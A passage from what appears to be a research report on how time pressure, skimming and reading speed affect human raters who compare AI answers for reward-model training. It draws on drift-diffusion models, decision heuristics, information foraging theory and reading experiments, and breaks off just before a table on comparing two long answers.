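The times were no better than random numbers for this purpose, and using them made the reward model worse. The ranking method was not at fault, because the score rose to 55.6 when the researchers ranked pairs by how far the four raters agreed. Information about strength therefore does help a reward model. The researchers suggest that the times failed because they included the time raters spent stating how strong their preference was, judging several separate qualities and justifying their answers.

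Even if the time to choose were recorded accurately, it would be a noisy measure of preference strength. For example, if two pairs have drift rates of 0.1 and 0.2 and the rater's threshold is always 10, the model predicts that the rater will decide faster on the pair with the weaker preference about a third of the time.

### When a longer text looks like a weaker preference

The time a rater spends reading depends on the length of the answers, not the strength of the preference. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that in language tasks the non-decision time may depend on the text, although their main analysis treats it as known. Suppose a rater with a threshold of 10 judges two pairs of answers, reading each pair in full at 240 words a minute before weighing the answers. The rater has a moderate preference in the short pair and a preference twice as strong in the long pair.

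| Pair | Drift rate v | Reading | Deciding | Recorded time | True v/b | Estimated v/b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two 150-word answers | 0.1 | 75 s | 76 s | 151 s | 0.010 | 0.0050 |
| Two 600-word answers | 0.2 | 300 s | 48 s | 348 s | 0.020 | 0.0028 |

The estimated preference is little more than half as strong for the longer pair as for the shorter one. Choices alone would rank the two correctly, at 98% for the longer pair and 88% for the shorter. Subtracting the same non-decision time from every response time does not fix the error. Subtracting 75 seconds, for example, corrects the shorter pair's estimate but raises the longer pair's only to 0.0035. A reward model trained on such estimates would learn small reward differences between long answers and large ones between short answers, regardless of the raters' actual preferences.

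Estimating reading time from the word count is better, but small errors matter because reading takes much longer than deciding. The long pair's estimate rises to 0.046 if the rater reads 10% faster than the project assumes, and falls to 0.012 if the rater reads 10% slower. People also weigh the answers while they read, so there may be no separate reading time to subtract.

Grouping pairs by length, as Kaufmann and colleagues did, avoids having to know the reading speed, but reading time still varies within each group. A pair with 1,200 words takes 50 seconds longer to read than one with 1,000, which is more than the 28-second difference in decision time between the two preferences in the table. Narrower length bands reduce this variation but leave fewer labels to compare. Grouping by length also doesn't account for other causes of slow reading, such as equations or an unfamiliar subject.

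Differences in caution also distort the results. Grouping labels by rater avoids the single threshold that Echenique and colleagues assume. But a rater who becomes hasty late in a shift would still seem to have stronger preferences, so the groups should also separate early labels from late ones.

Carelessness is the most damaging exception, because all these methods treat a quick choice as a sign of strong preference. With Echenique and colleagues' weights and a threshold of 10, a choice made after two seconds counts nearly 50 times as much as one made after 50 seconds. Careless raters who click at random therefore add a great deal of noise, and those who favour the first or longer answer can reverse the result. A few quick, careless clicks would also make the estimated threshold too low. Removing responses with impossibly short times would not catch raters who read only the opening paragraphs.

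Before training on response times, a project team can check whether they contain any information about preferences. The team could show the same raters a sample of pairs twice, some days apart, and compare each rater's quick and slow choices on texts of similar length. If quicker choices reflect stronger preferences, raters should repeat them more often than slow ones, as people did in the gambling task. A careless rater who always picks the longer answer would also pass this test, so the sample should include some pairs in which the shorter answer is known to be better.

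## Simpler judgement rules under time pressure

A rater in a hurry can choose after gathering less evidence, which the drift-diffusion model describes as a lower threshold. The rater can also use different evidence, such as how clearly each answer opens instead of whether it is right. If evidence arrives at a steady rate, a rater with a lower threshold still chooses the better answer more than half the time, whereas a rater who uses different evidence may consistently choose the worse one.

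### Three rules applied to one pair

Suppose a rater who had read both mortgage answers in full would score them out of 10 as follows. The weights show how much each attribute should count.

| Attribute | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 50% | 6 | 9 |
| Completeness | 25% | 6 | 4 |
| Clarity | 15% | 9 | 5 |
| Length | 10% | 6 | 6 |

Answer A loses points for the wrong penalty. Answer B spends so long on qualifications that it leaves other things out.

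In weighted adding, the rater multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. B wins by 6.85 to 6.45, because its lead on correctness makes up for its weaknesses elsewhere.

In take-the-best, also called lexicographic choice, the rater compares the answers on the most important attribute and picks the one that scores higher, moving to the next attribute only if there is a tie. B wins again, by 9 to 6 on correctness, so the rater doesn't use the other scores.

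In elimination by aspects, which Amos Tversky proposed in 1972, the rater checks one attribute at a time, starting with the most important, and rejects any option that scores below a set minimum. With a minimum of 5, both answers pass on correctness, but B fails on completeness, so the rater chooses A.

The verdict also flips if the rater uses take-the-best but starts with whatever is quickest to judge. Length is visible at a glance, but the answers tie on it. Clarity comes next, and A wins 9 to 5. A hurried rater may well prefer this order, because judging correctness means reading as far as the penalty near the end.

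### What people do when time runs short

In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1986), an early version of a 1988 article, Payne, Bettman and Johnson used a simulation to find out which decision rules work best under time pressure. They applied ten rules to random problems with two, five or eight options and counted the elementary steps each rule took, such as reading a score or adding two numbers. They measured accuracy on a scale where a random choice scores 0% and weighted adding with no time limit scores 100%.

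With no limit on steps, weighted adding took 160 steps on average and take-the-best took 60. Take-the-best was 90% accurate when the weights were very unequal, but less than 70% accurate when they were similar. In the problems with very unequal weights, a limit of 50 steps cut the accuracy of weighted adding to between 24% and 28%. Take-the-best was still about 60% accurate under that limit, and elimination by aspects was slightly more accurate. Someone who adds up scores one option at a time may run out of time before looking at some of the options.

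Simpler rules save much less effort when there is little to compare. With two options and two attributes, weighted adding took 28 steps and take-the-best took 21. With eight options and eight attributes, they took 400 and 173. A rater who compares two answers therefore has less to gain from a simpler rule than one who ranks nine.

Payne and colleagues then tested whether people adapt in the same way. Sixteen students each chose among four gambles 40 times, with a 15-second limit on half the choices. The gambles in a set had the same four probabilities but different payoffs, so the probabilities acted as weights. The screen hid each figure in a box until the student moved the mouse over it, and software recorded every look. Ten other students did the same task with a 25-second limit.

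| Measure | No limit → 15 s | No limit → 25 s |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened per choice | 35.0 → 16.7 | 37.3 → 23.2 |
| Seconds per look | 0.67 → 0.49 | 0.65 → 0.56 |
| Share of time on the likeliest outcome | 37% → 40% | 31% → 33% |
| Search pattern, from −1 (by attribute) to +1 (by option) | −0.22 → −0.28 | no reliable change |

The 15-second and 25-second groups both spent less time looking at each figure. The 15-second group also focused more on the most likely outcome, but the evidence that the 25-second group did so was marginal. Only the 15-second group moved towards comparing options attribute by attribute, as people do in take-the-best and elimination by aspects. Payne and colleagues suggest that people first speed up, then filter out less important information, and switch to a different decision rule only if that is not enough.

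The evidence for the last step is weak. The change in search pattern was small and narrowly missed statistical significance, although the students also divided their time less evenly across attributes, and that change was reliable. Their search pattern changed about four times as much when one outcome was much more likely than the others. The proposed sequence is also based on comparing two small groups rather than observing the same people as they were given less time.

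The 15-second limit reduced accuracy much less after practice. In the first 20 choices, it cut accuracy from 63% to 33%. In the last 20, accuracy was 63% with the limit and 61% without it. A project that tests a time limit only on new raters might therefore overestimate how much accuracy practised raters would lose.

People can feel time pressure without a deadline. In *Inferences under time pressure*, Rieskamp and Hoffrage (2008) ran three studies in which participants looked up information on a screen before making an inference. Some had a time limit on each choice, while others lost opportunities by being slow, as raters on per-item pay do. The simpler take-the-best rule predicted their answers best under high pressure of either kind, whereas a weighted sum of all the information did so under low pressure.

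*When time is money* reports two more experiments on this kind of pressure. People generally adapted well, but when slowness was costly, they earned less when aiming for accuracy than when aiming to save effort. Telling raters to be careful without changing how they are paid could create the same conflict between accuracy and earnings.

In these experiments, every box took about the same time to open, so a hurried student could go straight to the most important figure. A rater can't check correctness that quickly, so people who adapt sensibly to time pressure in the laboratory may adapt badly when they judge long answers.

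### Several rules or one process

Even if take-the-best predicts hurried choices better than other rules do, people may not have switched rules. *Decision Field Theory* (Busemeyer and Townsend, 1993) offers another explanation, based on a sequential-sampling model. In this model, a person's attention moves from one feature of the options to another, and the feature they are attending to at each moment pushes the running total towards one option.

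In a simplified version for the mortgage answers, each look at correctness moves the total three points towards B. Each look at completeness moves it two points towards A, and each look at clarity four points towards A, while looking at length leaves it unchanged. If the rater looks at each attribute in proportion to its weight, the total moves an average of 0.4 points towards B per look, which is also B's winning margin under weighted adding. Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend (2001), in *Multialternative Decision Field Theory*, show that weighted adding is a special case of their extension of the theory to several options.

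Suppose that the rater always looks at clarity first, and that later looks are chosen at random according to the weights. With a threshold of four points, the rater chooses A after a single look, as would someone who uses take-the-best and starts with clarity. With a threshold of 20, the rater follows the same rule but chooses B more than four times in five, so changing the threshold alone is enough to reverse the usual verdict.

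Records of what raters look at cannot easily separate the two explanations, because a rater with a low threshold also skips most of the information. A better test is to vary something that would make no difference under take-the-best. If a rater decides on clarity alone, the choice should be the same whether A leads by four points or two, and whether or not the rater has noticed A's mistake. If the rater accumulates evidence, a bigger lead should make the choice faster and more consistent, and a known mistake should make it slower and less confident.

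In an article included in the dissertation *Cognitive Processes Underlying Heuristic Decision Making*, Dummel, Rummel and Voss (2016) conclude that people do not ignore additional information in take-the-best decisions. This favours a single-process explanation, at least for the decisions they studied.

When people choose between two options, adding a third that is similar to one of them but slightly worse tends to make that one more popular. In decision field theory this effect builds up over time, so time pressure should weaken it, whereas an effect produced by a quick shortcut should get stronger. Experiments have found that time pressure weakens the effect, which also supports the single-process explanation.

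### Random error and shared bias

The effect of haste on training data depends mostly on whether raters make different mistakes or the same one. Suppose that 25 raters judge the mortgage answers with a drift rate of 0.1 towards B, and that haste lowers their thresholds from 10 to 5. Each rater now chooses B 73% of the time instead of 88%, but the majority still favours B more than 99% of the time because the errors are random and largely cancel out.

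If haste also makes 40% of raters judge by clarity alone and choose A, B's expected share of the vote falls to 44%. When raters share a bias like this, adding more of them makes the wrong verdict more likely. The majority favours B only about one time in four with 25 raters, and about one time in ten with 101.

Random errors on one pair of answers are unrelated to those on the next, so they shrink the differences a reward model learns between answers without favouring any kind of answer. But if hurried raters favour clear writing, every pair in which the clearer answer is less correct pushes the reward model in the same direction. It learns to give clarity too much weight, and developers then train the AI system to score well under that weighting.

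A lower threshold alone can create a shared bias rather than harmless random error, as it did in the decision field example, where every rater looked at clarity first. If raters switched to different simple rules, some of their errors would cancel. A project therefore needs to know what hurried raters look at first, even if it can't tell whether they have changed rules.

A study could test whether hurried raters share a bias towards clearer answers by planting errors in the clearer answer of some pairs and having raters judge these pairs with and without a time limit. Random error can push the vote towards an even split but not beyond it, so if most unhurried raters chose the correct answer and most hurried raters chose the clearer one, the hurried raters would share a bias.

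### Judging text in limited time

Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, asked 760 people to judge whether 32 news headlines were true. About half of them had to answer within six seconds or lose the bonus for that headline. The time limit reduced accuracy from 72.7% to 69.6%. It also reduced people's estimated ability to tell true headlines from false ones, from 1.44 to 1.17 on the same scale as d′. Both groups leaned towards answering "false", and the limit did not measurably change this.

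The study also tested whether people relied more on easy cues when they hurried. People were much more likely to call a headline true if it seemed familiar, but this tendency was slightly weaker under time pressure. Their tendency to believe headlines that suited their politics did not change. Haste therefore seems to have added mostly random error to judgements of these short texts.

Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026), in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, found that students rated false news items as more accurate when their reading time was limited, while their ratings of true items did not reliably change. For two weeks, 110 students received three news items a day on their phones, each up to a few sentences long. Each item was an original, an AI paraphrase or a version into which an AI model had inserted false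 information. In some trials the text disappeared after seven seconds, but the students could take as long as they liked to rate its accuracy from 1 to 5. Across 4,189 trials, the reading limit raised the ratings of false items by 0.22 points, and the gap between the ratings of true and false items shrank by about a quarter.

A plausible explanation is that students who missed the false detail had no reason to doubt the rest. Any verifier who skips the wrong penalty in Answer A would err in the same direction. But the time limit also removed the text before the students answered, whereas in the other condition it stayed on the screen. The effect could therefore come from being unable to recheck the text as well as from reading it quickly.

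Sultan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a similar one-sided result. Bago and colleagues had people judge headlines within seven seconds while doing a second task, then let them revise their answers with no time limit or second task. The revised answers were more accurate, mainly because people believed fewer false headlines.

Longer texts give people more ways to save time, including asking an AI system for help. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people seven documents about a company that had contaminated a town's water. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay on whether the town should accept the company's settlement offer. They had access to a chatbot supplied with the documents for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it, or none of it. Essays earned points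 mainly for valid arguments, references to documents and comments on whether a source was trustworthy, and lost points for faults such as made-up claims.

| Chatbot access | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Throughout | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Last third | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| None | 2.8 | 5.8 |

Having the chatbot from the start seemed to help people who had 10 minutes and hinder those who had 30. The interaction between access and time was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons with the no-chatbot groups was. Among people with 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout also remembered less of the documents than those without it and were worse at judging which sources to trust (34% correct versus 44%).

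With the extra 20 minutes, people without the chatbot added about two valid arguments to their essays. Among those who had it throughout, the number of arguments that did not also appear in the chatbot's replies barely changed.

The experiment measured essay quality, not the accuracy of verdicts, so it does not show that a chatbot would make raters choose the wrong answer. It does suggest that extra time helps people less when they start from a chatbot's account of the material. If many hurried raters relied on the same assistant and it failed to flag the wrong penalty, they would probably all miss it too.

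## When a reader leaves a passage

A reader who doesn't have time for a whole text has to choose which parts to skip before knowing what they contain. After reading enough of one paragraph, the reader usually moves on to another instead of answering, and the skipped parts provide no evidence for the eventual answer.

Information foraging theory compares a reader deciding when to leave a passage to an animal looking for food. A bird picks berries more and more slowly as a bush empties, and at some point it does better to fly to the next bush. Pirolli and Card (1999), in *Information foraging*, applied the same reasoning to people who find information in clusters. Each passage is like a bush, and getting to the next one takes time.

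### The rate at which to leave

The rule for leaving is the marginal value theorem, which Eric Charnov published in 1976. Let g(t) be what a reader has gained after t seconds in a passage, and let τ be the time it takes to move to the next one. If all passages are alike and the reader spends t seconds on each, the long-run rate of gain is

R = g(t) / (t + τ).

One more second in the passage adds about g′(t), the current rate of gain. Staying raises the average as long as g′(t) is greater than R, and lowers it after that. The best moment to leave is therefore when

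g′(t) = g(t) / (t + τ),

which means that the current rate of gain has fallen to the average rate available, counting the time spent moving.

For example, let g(t) = 1 − exp(−t/60), where 1 stands for everything useful in the passage. The reader has 63% of it after one minute and 86% after two. The condition for leaving becomes exp(t/60) = 1 + (t + τ)/60. If moving on takes 10 seconds, the reader should leave after about 32 seconds, having extracted 41%. If moving on takes 60 seconds, the reader should stay for about 69 seconds and extract 68%.

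| Time in each passage | Extracted | Passages' worth per minute, 10 s to move on | Passages' worth per minute, 60 s to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 15% | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| 32 s | 41% | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| 69 s | 68% | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| 180 s | 95% | 0.30 | 0.24 |

When moving to the next passage takes little time, a reader who extracts 95% of the information in each passage learns about half as fast as one who leaves after 32 seconds. This assumes another equally good passage is always available.

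When passages differ, the reader should leave each one when its rate of gain falls to the average for the whole text, which means spending longer on passages that offer more. If most passages are like those above and moving to the next one takes 10 seconds, the average is just under 1% of a passage per second. The reader should then spend 42 seconds longer on a passage that offers twice as much as the others. A passage that offers half as much starts at 0.83% per second, already below the average, so the reader should skip it as soon as it is clear how little it offers.

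The case for leaving a passage early depends on diminishing returns. Pirolli and Card (1995), in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, analysed how people scan lists of document titles in which relevant and irrelevant ones are mixed at random. The gain from such a list grows at a constant rate, so a reader who has good reason to start it should also finish it. If the titles were sorted by relevance, the gain would slow further down the list, and people would find more per minute but leave each list sooner. Pirolli and Card suspect that returns diminish in most information tasks, for instance because relevant documents repeat one another.

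Some evidence suggests that readers respond to the effort of moving. In *Text Skimming*, Duggan and Payne (2009) describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which some people had to click a button to see a page of instructions. Those people read more at each visit than people who could always see the page.

It is less clear how anyone could follow the rule exactly. Eliassen (2009) asks how a forager can know the average rate in its habitat, or measure its own rate when it comes across food at random. Readers have the same problem because useful sentences are not evenly spaced.

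Payne, Duggan and Neth (2007), in *Discretionary task interleaving*, used word puzzles to study when people leave a task. People made as many words as they could from two sets of letters, switching between sets whenever they liked. They spent more time on the richer set, as the theorem requires, but waited longer after their last word before leaving the poorer one. Someone who left both sets at the same rate of gain would have waited about equally long. A simpler rule (Green, 1984) could explain most of the switches. Under this rule, each success raises the person's estimate of what remains, and each second without one lowers it.

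A rater might do something similar by allowing each paragraph 10 seconds, plus 10 more for every useful point. Reading at 240 words a minute, this rater would abandon any paragraph whose first 40 words only restated the question.

### Information scent

Before they start a passage, readers can also use cues such as a heading or the wording of a link to judge whether it is worth reading. The theory's term for these cues is "information scent".

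*SNIF-ACT* (Fu and Pirolli, 2007) calculates a link's scent by adding up how strongly each of its words is associated with the words in the reader's goal, based on how often they occur together in large collections of text. For someone looking for medical treatments for cancer, "patient" has a strong scent because it often occurs near "medical". The simulated reader goes through the links on a page in order and decides after each whether to follow one, look at the next or go back. This model matched the behaviour of 74 web users better than one that used only a link's position on the page.

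In a long AI answer, headings and first sentences could play the same role. A rater checking the costs of repaying a mortgage early would probably read a section headed "Early-repayment charges" but might skip one headed "Other things to consider", even if that section gave the wrong penalty. Scent also only suggests what a passage is about, so it doesn't help the rater judge whether the passage is correct.

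### Dividing a fixed time between texts

A reader with a few texts and a time limit can use the same reasoning, spending each minute where it adds most. For example, an easy text might offer one unit of knowledge quickly, with a gain of 1 − exp(−t/2) after t minutes, while a hard one offers two units slowly, with a gain of 2 − 2exp(−t/10). The reader should spend 47% of the time on the easy text if they have five minutes for both, and 27% if they have 15. Time pressure should therefore push readers towards easier texts.

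In 2007, Reader and Payne gave people either seven or 15 minutes to learn about the human heart from four online texts, not enough time to read them all thoroughly. The texts were about 1,600 words each and ranged from a children's book to a medical textbook, but the menu didn't show which was which. Readers who already knew more about the heart spent more time on the harder texts. Those with 15 minutes spent 36% of it on the easiest text and 13% on the hardest. However, the seven-minute group favoured the easiest text less than the 15-minute group did, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

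Wilkinson, Reader and Payne (2012) suggest in *Adaptive browsing* that seven minutes was too short for preferences to emerge. They ran two further experiments with the same texts. The first compared a 15-minute limit with a limit of 30 to 45 minutes, and the second compared readers who expected easy questions afterwards with readers who expected difficult ones.

| Condition | Time on easiest text | Time on hardest text |
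|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 40% | 11% |
| 30 to 45 minutes | 26% | 17% |
| Expecting easy questions | 43% | 9% |
| Expecting difficult questions | 21% | 19% |

Both shifts are in the direction expected of a sensible reader. A version of the first experiment with eight texts gave the same pattern. The groups had only 15 people each in the first experiment and 12 each in the second. In the second experiment, only the change for the easiest text was reliable on its own.

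Few readers in the first experiment compared the texts before settling down. Only 7% looked at four or more texts in the first third of their time, whereas for 77% the longest visit to each text was the first. Wilkinson and colleagues call the second pattern satisficing, meaning that readers stay with a text until their rate of learning drops below an acceptable level, then move to the next. The pattern alone is weak evidence of satisficing, because anyone who reads each text once and rarely goes back will show it, whatever their reason for leaving. The shifts in the table are better evidence because they show that readers were reacting to what they read.

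When Reader and Payne added a short overview of each text, sampling the texts to compare them before reading became the most common strategy, although people learned no more. A summary at the top of each AI answer might similarly change how raters divide their reading among the answers.

### Where skimmers look

Duggan and Payne studied skimming within a single document. They gave 32 students just over five minutes to skim a magazine article of more than 3,000 words, shown on 11 screen pages. To finish it, the students would have had to read 600 words a minute. An eye tracker produced usable recordings for 28 of the students.

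The students spent more time per word on the first half of a paragraph than on the second, and more on paragraphs near the top of a page than on those further down. They also spent longer on the early pages. Not counting return visits, 28 of the 32 went through the pages in order. These patterns fit a reader who starts every paragraph and abandons those that provide too little information. Duggan and Payne suggest two reasons why readers also gain less as they move through a page or a document: later paragraphs repeat what a reader could already infer, and writers tend to put important things first.

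The preference for early pages is the weakest part of this evidence. Students reached only about nine of the 11 pages on average, so they may have spent less time on the last pages because they ran out of time. In a companion experiment, people who had to read half an article straight through at their normal speed also spent longest on its first pages. The difference within paragraphs appeared at every position on the page that the researchers analysed, so running out of time explains it less easily.

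Duggan and Payne (2011), in *Skim reading by satisficing*, reanalysed the students' eye movements and found that they had directed their attention to the most important information, which helped them on a later memory test. A habit of reading the first halves of paragraphs would not by itself have produced this result, because the researchers had balanced the important and unimportant test sentences between the two halves. The students also tended to glance over a whole page before settling to read, which may have helped them choose what to read.

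Strukelj and Niehorster (2018), in *One page of text*, recorded people's eye movements on single pages and found that skimmers spread their time evenly from top to bottom, more so than people reading normally. People checking the spelling also spread their time evenly, but read more slowly. A preference for openings may therefore depend on having a long text or a strict time limit.

### When learning slows and when the answer is clear

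A rater using an evidence threshold stops reading when the choice is clear, whereas one using the marginal value rule stops when learning slows. These points often coincide, but they differ when the text is repetitive. If an undecided rater reaches a paragraph that restates earlier points, the rater reads on under a fixed threshold, because the evidence hasn't changed, but leaves under the marginal value rule, because there is little left to learn. The rules also differ when a serious mistake in the first paragraph settles the choice but the rest of the text is full of new information. The rater would then stop under the threshold but continue under the marginal value rule.

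A rater also cannot use the marginal value rule to choose an answer. They could use it to decide when to leave a paragraph, and use an evidence threshold to decide when to answer. Leaving a paragraph early would then change the evidence that counts toward the threshold, so even a careful rater with a high threshold might never see the wrong penalty.

How far the rules differ depends on what counts as gain. If gain means the probability of choosing correctly, the marginal value rule becomes the calculation that gave the best-paid threshold earlier. Each item is a patch, and the fixed time per item is the time needed to move to the next one, which is why a longer fixed time justified more care. New facts that cannot change the choice add no gain. But if raters judge gain by how much they feel they are learning, they will stay with interesting passages and leave dull ones, even when this does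 not help them choose. We cannot tell from the reading experiments which kind of gain raters would follow, because the participants were studying for a test.

### Predictions for raters

If raters read as Duggan and Payne's students did, the openings of answers and paragraphs should influence their choices more than the endings. Suppose half of all raters leave a paragraph midway, and 90% of those who reach the wrong penalty notice it. Then 90% of raters will notice it if it appears in the first half of the paragraph, but only 45% if it appears in the second. Raters are even less likely to notice a flaw near the end of a long answer, because some will have chosen before they get there.

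Fluent repetition should make raters leave a passage early. In the earlier example, a passage that offered half as much as usual was not worth reading at all, so raters could easily miss a new error in the middle of a familiar-sounding paragraph. This effect depends on the contrast with the rest of the text. If every passage offered half as much, the average rate would halve too, and the reader should again stay for 32 seconds. Raters are therefore most likely to miss an error in a repetitive paragraph of an otherwise informative answer.

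A rater may also leave a passage sooner if it repeats points from an answer they have just read. Two answers to the same mortgage question will share many points, so the second one offers less new information, and the rater may miss more of its mistakes. If a project always showed one model's answers on the left, and raters usually started there, this would bias the comparison in favor of the other model. Assigning the sides at random would remove that bias, but raters could still miss mistakes in the answer they read second.

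None of the reading experiments described here tested these predictions on AI text. Their participants read texts written by people, and none had to choose the better of two answers or find a factual mistake. The news study by Shevchenko and colleagues included AI-written items, but it varied the reading time and not the position of the false detail, and the items were only a few sentences long, so readers had little to skip. The predictions may also hold less well for verifiers than for raters, because someone who expects an error might read more evenly, as the spelling checkers did. However, looking for a misspelt word is very different from checking a claim.

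A project could test the effect of repetition by planting the same wrong penalty in two versions of an answer and restating an earlier point just before the error in one of them. The restatement gives no evidence for or against the answer, so if raters relied only on a fixed threshold, about as many should catch the error in each version. If fewer catch it after the restatement, and eye tracking shows that those who missed it skipped the sentence containing it, raters are leaving passages when learning slows.

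## What skimming and speed reading cost in comprehension

Readers who leave passages early get through a text faster but take in less of it. Estimating how much less first requires knowing how fast people read when they don't skim.

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Adults silently reading English non-fiction averaged 238 words a minute, and most read between 175 and 300. The average for fiction was about 260. Textbooks often give 300 as the normal speed, which Brysbaert traces partly to a table covering ten readers, probably students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

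Harder texts take longer to read. In one experiment that Brysbaert cites, people read easy texts at 262 words a minute and difficult ones at 182. People also read more slowly in a second language, which matters for projects that recruit raters around the world.

Reading speeds measured in a laboratory may overestimate how fast people read when they work unobserved, as many raters do. In another study, students took 34 minutes to read a textbook chapter in a laboratory, while those who read it at home reported taking 69 minutes. The two groups did equally well on a quiz, so the extra time at home probably went on distractions.

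### Why people can't simply read faster

A reader's eyes stop about four times a second and take in around seven letters at each stop, which works out at roughly 280 words a minute. Comprehension of speeded-up speech also drops more steeply beyond about 275 words a minute, even though listening requires no eye movements. Brysbaert concludes that reading speed is in line with the fastest speech people can follow, which suggests that both depend on how quickly people process language.

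Many speed-reading apps rapidly flash one word at a time so that the eyes hardly have to move, according to the Association for Psychological Science's summary of a 2016 review. Chen (1986), in *Effects of reading span and textual coherence on rapid-sequential reading*, compared this kind of display with ordinary pages at 300 and 600 words a minute. People remembered the meaning and the wording better at the slower rate.

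The review *So Much to Read, So Little Time* (Rayner, Schotter and colleagues, 2016) concludes that people are unlikely to double or triple their reading speed, say from 250 to 500 or 750 words a minute, and still understand a text as well. Skimming gives moderate comprehension, which is enough for some purposes. The way to read faster without losing comprehension is to become better at the language, for instance by reading more and learning more words.

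PsyPost's *Speed reading promises are too good to be true scientists find* reports that people who seem to understand texts at very high speeds usually know a lot about the subject already, and that without such knowledge they often can't answer substantive questions about what they have read. An expert rater might likewise judge an answer sensibly after reading little of it.

The fastest rater in the short-story comparison got through nearly 600 words a minute, more than twice the average reading speed for fiction. Even a professional reader was probably skimming at that pace.

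### Main points and details fade together

In four experiments published in 1982 and described by Duggan and Payne, Michael Masson tested whether people who skim lose only the unimportant parts of a text. People read texts of 400 to 1,000 words at different speeds, then judged whether statements agreed with what they had read. The statements covered main points, details, and inferences from the text. As reading speed rose, d′ fell by about the same amount for all three kinds.

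Faster readers also took longer to judge details, but no longer to judge main points. Masson suggested that these readers could not pick out the important passages by eye, but thought more about the important information once they had read it.

Ronald Carver reached a similar result in 1984 with 102 college students. As Carver (1997) describes in *Reading for One Second, One Minute, or One Year*, the students saw short passages for about 6 to 90 seconds. He measured comprehension in four ways: the students estimated how much they had understood, chose the best title, supplied missing verbs and matched halves of sentences. The four scores fell almost together as reading time decreased, even though choosing a title depends on the main point and supplying a verb depends on detail. The scores differed noticeably only at about 12 seconds, where they ranged from 35% to 55%.

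According to Carver's theory, people reading at their normal pace understand a roughly constant share of what they read, so someone who would understand 80% of a passage but stops halfway understands 40% of the whole passage.

In an earlier experiment, Carver used film and speeded-up recordings to present passages at 83 to 500 words a minute. He multiplied the share of each passage that people understood by the presentation rate to get the amount they understood per minute. In 15 of 16 comparisons, this amount peaked near 300 words a minute, whether people were reading or listening. At 500, they understood less of the passage and less per minute than at 300. A hurried reader would therefore learn more by reading part of a text at 300 words a minute than all of it at 500.

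But Carver's participants couldn't choose what to skip, and a 100-word passage leaves little to choose from. Duggan and Payne make this objection to the earlier research in general. They add that equal falls in d′ don't necessarily mean equal losses of memory, because people remember main points better to begin with. In one of Masson's experiments, d′ at normal speed was about 2.2 for main points and 1.8 for details.

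### Skimming compared with reading half

Duggan and Payne therefore used longer texts and asked instead whether people with time to read only half of an article learn more by skimming all of it or by reading half of it properly.

In the first experiment, 32 students skimmed one article of just over 3,000 words and read half of another at their normal pace, with a little over five minutes for each. They then judged 54 statements about the whole article as true or false, including some about the half they might not have seen. Twenty other students had rated how much each point mattered to the article's general meaning.

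| Statements | d′, skimming | d′, half the text | True ones accepted, skimming / half | False ones accepted, skimming / half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main points | 1.67 | 1.13 | 83% / 67% | 28% / 29% |
| Details | 0.92 | 0.86 | 70% / 61% | 40% / 32% |
| Inferences | 1.38 | 1.21 | 77% / 68% | 31% / 27% |

Skimming was clearly better for main points, but the differences for details and inferences were not statistically significant. The comparison does not show how much comprehension people lose by skimming instead of reading the whole text, because nobody had time to read it all. Masson's experiments are the better evidence on that point.

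The skimmers were also more inclined to answer "true", whatever the statement, so their advantage on main points came entirely from accepting more true statements. They were no better at rejecting false ones, and they accepted more false details than the students who had read half the text. A verifier with the same tendency would let more errors through.

This bias is less certain than the gain in memory. Students who had read only half the article may have answered "false" to anything unfamiliar, which would make the skimmers look more accepting than they were. The bias reappeared in only one of three later experiments, and only among students who skimmed second. Sultan and colleagues found no such shift when people judged headlines under time pressure.

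In Duggan and Payne's second experiment, the other group read either the first or the second half of every paragraph, with rows of Xs in place of the rest, instead of half the article. Skimming now had no reliable advantage. For main points, d′ was 1.42 after skimming, 1.27 after reading the first halves and 1.21 after reading the second halves. The difference between first and second halves was not reliable either, although the researchers had expected first halves to be more useful.

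Two further experiments presented the articles as small websites. In one, readers could move only up and down a hierarchy of pages, and skimming was no better than reading half the pages (1.19 against 1.22 for main points). In the other, different students could also move sideways, and skimming was again better than reading half the pages (1.44 against 1.05). The comparison between the two experiments is indirect because they were run separately, but it suggests that hiding parts of an answer behind tabs on a rating page could make skimming less effective.

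### Selecting or only sampling

Skimmers might do well because they find the important passages, or just because they read a little of everything. The second experiment favours the latter explanation, because people who read half of every paragraph did about as well as skimmers. Reading this way covers every topic in the article, while reading half the article straight through misses the topics in the other half. Duggan and Payne accept that this wider sampling may be the main reason for the gain in their first experiment.

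However, the eye-tracking evidence that skimmers favour important information comes from that same experiment. Both findings can be true if favouring important information helps only slightly. Skimming had an advantage of 0.15 to 0.21 on main points, which is too small to distinguish from chance with 32 students.

Raters might miss errors even if they choose well which parts to read. The students in these experiments were looking for what mattered to the general meaning of an article. In a long answer about repaying a mortgage, the size of the penalty could matter little to the general meaning and still make the advice wrong.

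### Remembering a text and judging it

All these experiments tested memory when readers no longer had the text, but raters and verifiers can usually look back at it. The tests may therefore underestimate what a skimmer could find out. *Effects of Inconsistent Information on Text Processing* reports that readers looked back more often at sentences that conflicted with information elsewhere in the text, although they varied widely in whether they noticed the conflict.

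Looking back at a text helps most when readers know where to look. After skimming in the first experiment, students picked the right page out of 11 for only 22% of main points and 26% of details, compared with the 9% expected from guessing. Students who had read half the article did about as well, so neither group had a good idea of where information was in the text.

A memory test can also overstate how well skimmers would verify text. Test-takers see one claim at a time and judge whether it is right, whereas a verifier has to notice an unmarked false claim among hundreds of sound sentences. The scores are therefore a reasonable guide to what people take in when they skim, but a poor estimate of how many errors they would catch.

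### Two long answers in a minute

Suppose a rater has to compare two 1,500-word answers. The table shows how long it would take to go through both once and how much of them the rater would cover in a 60-second judgement.

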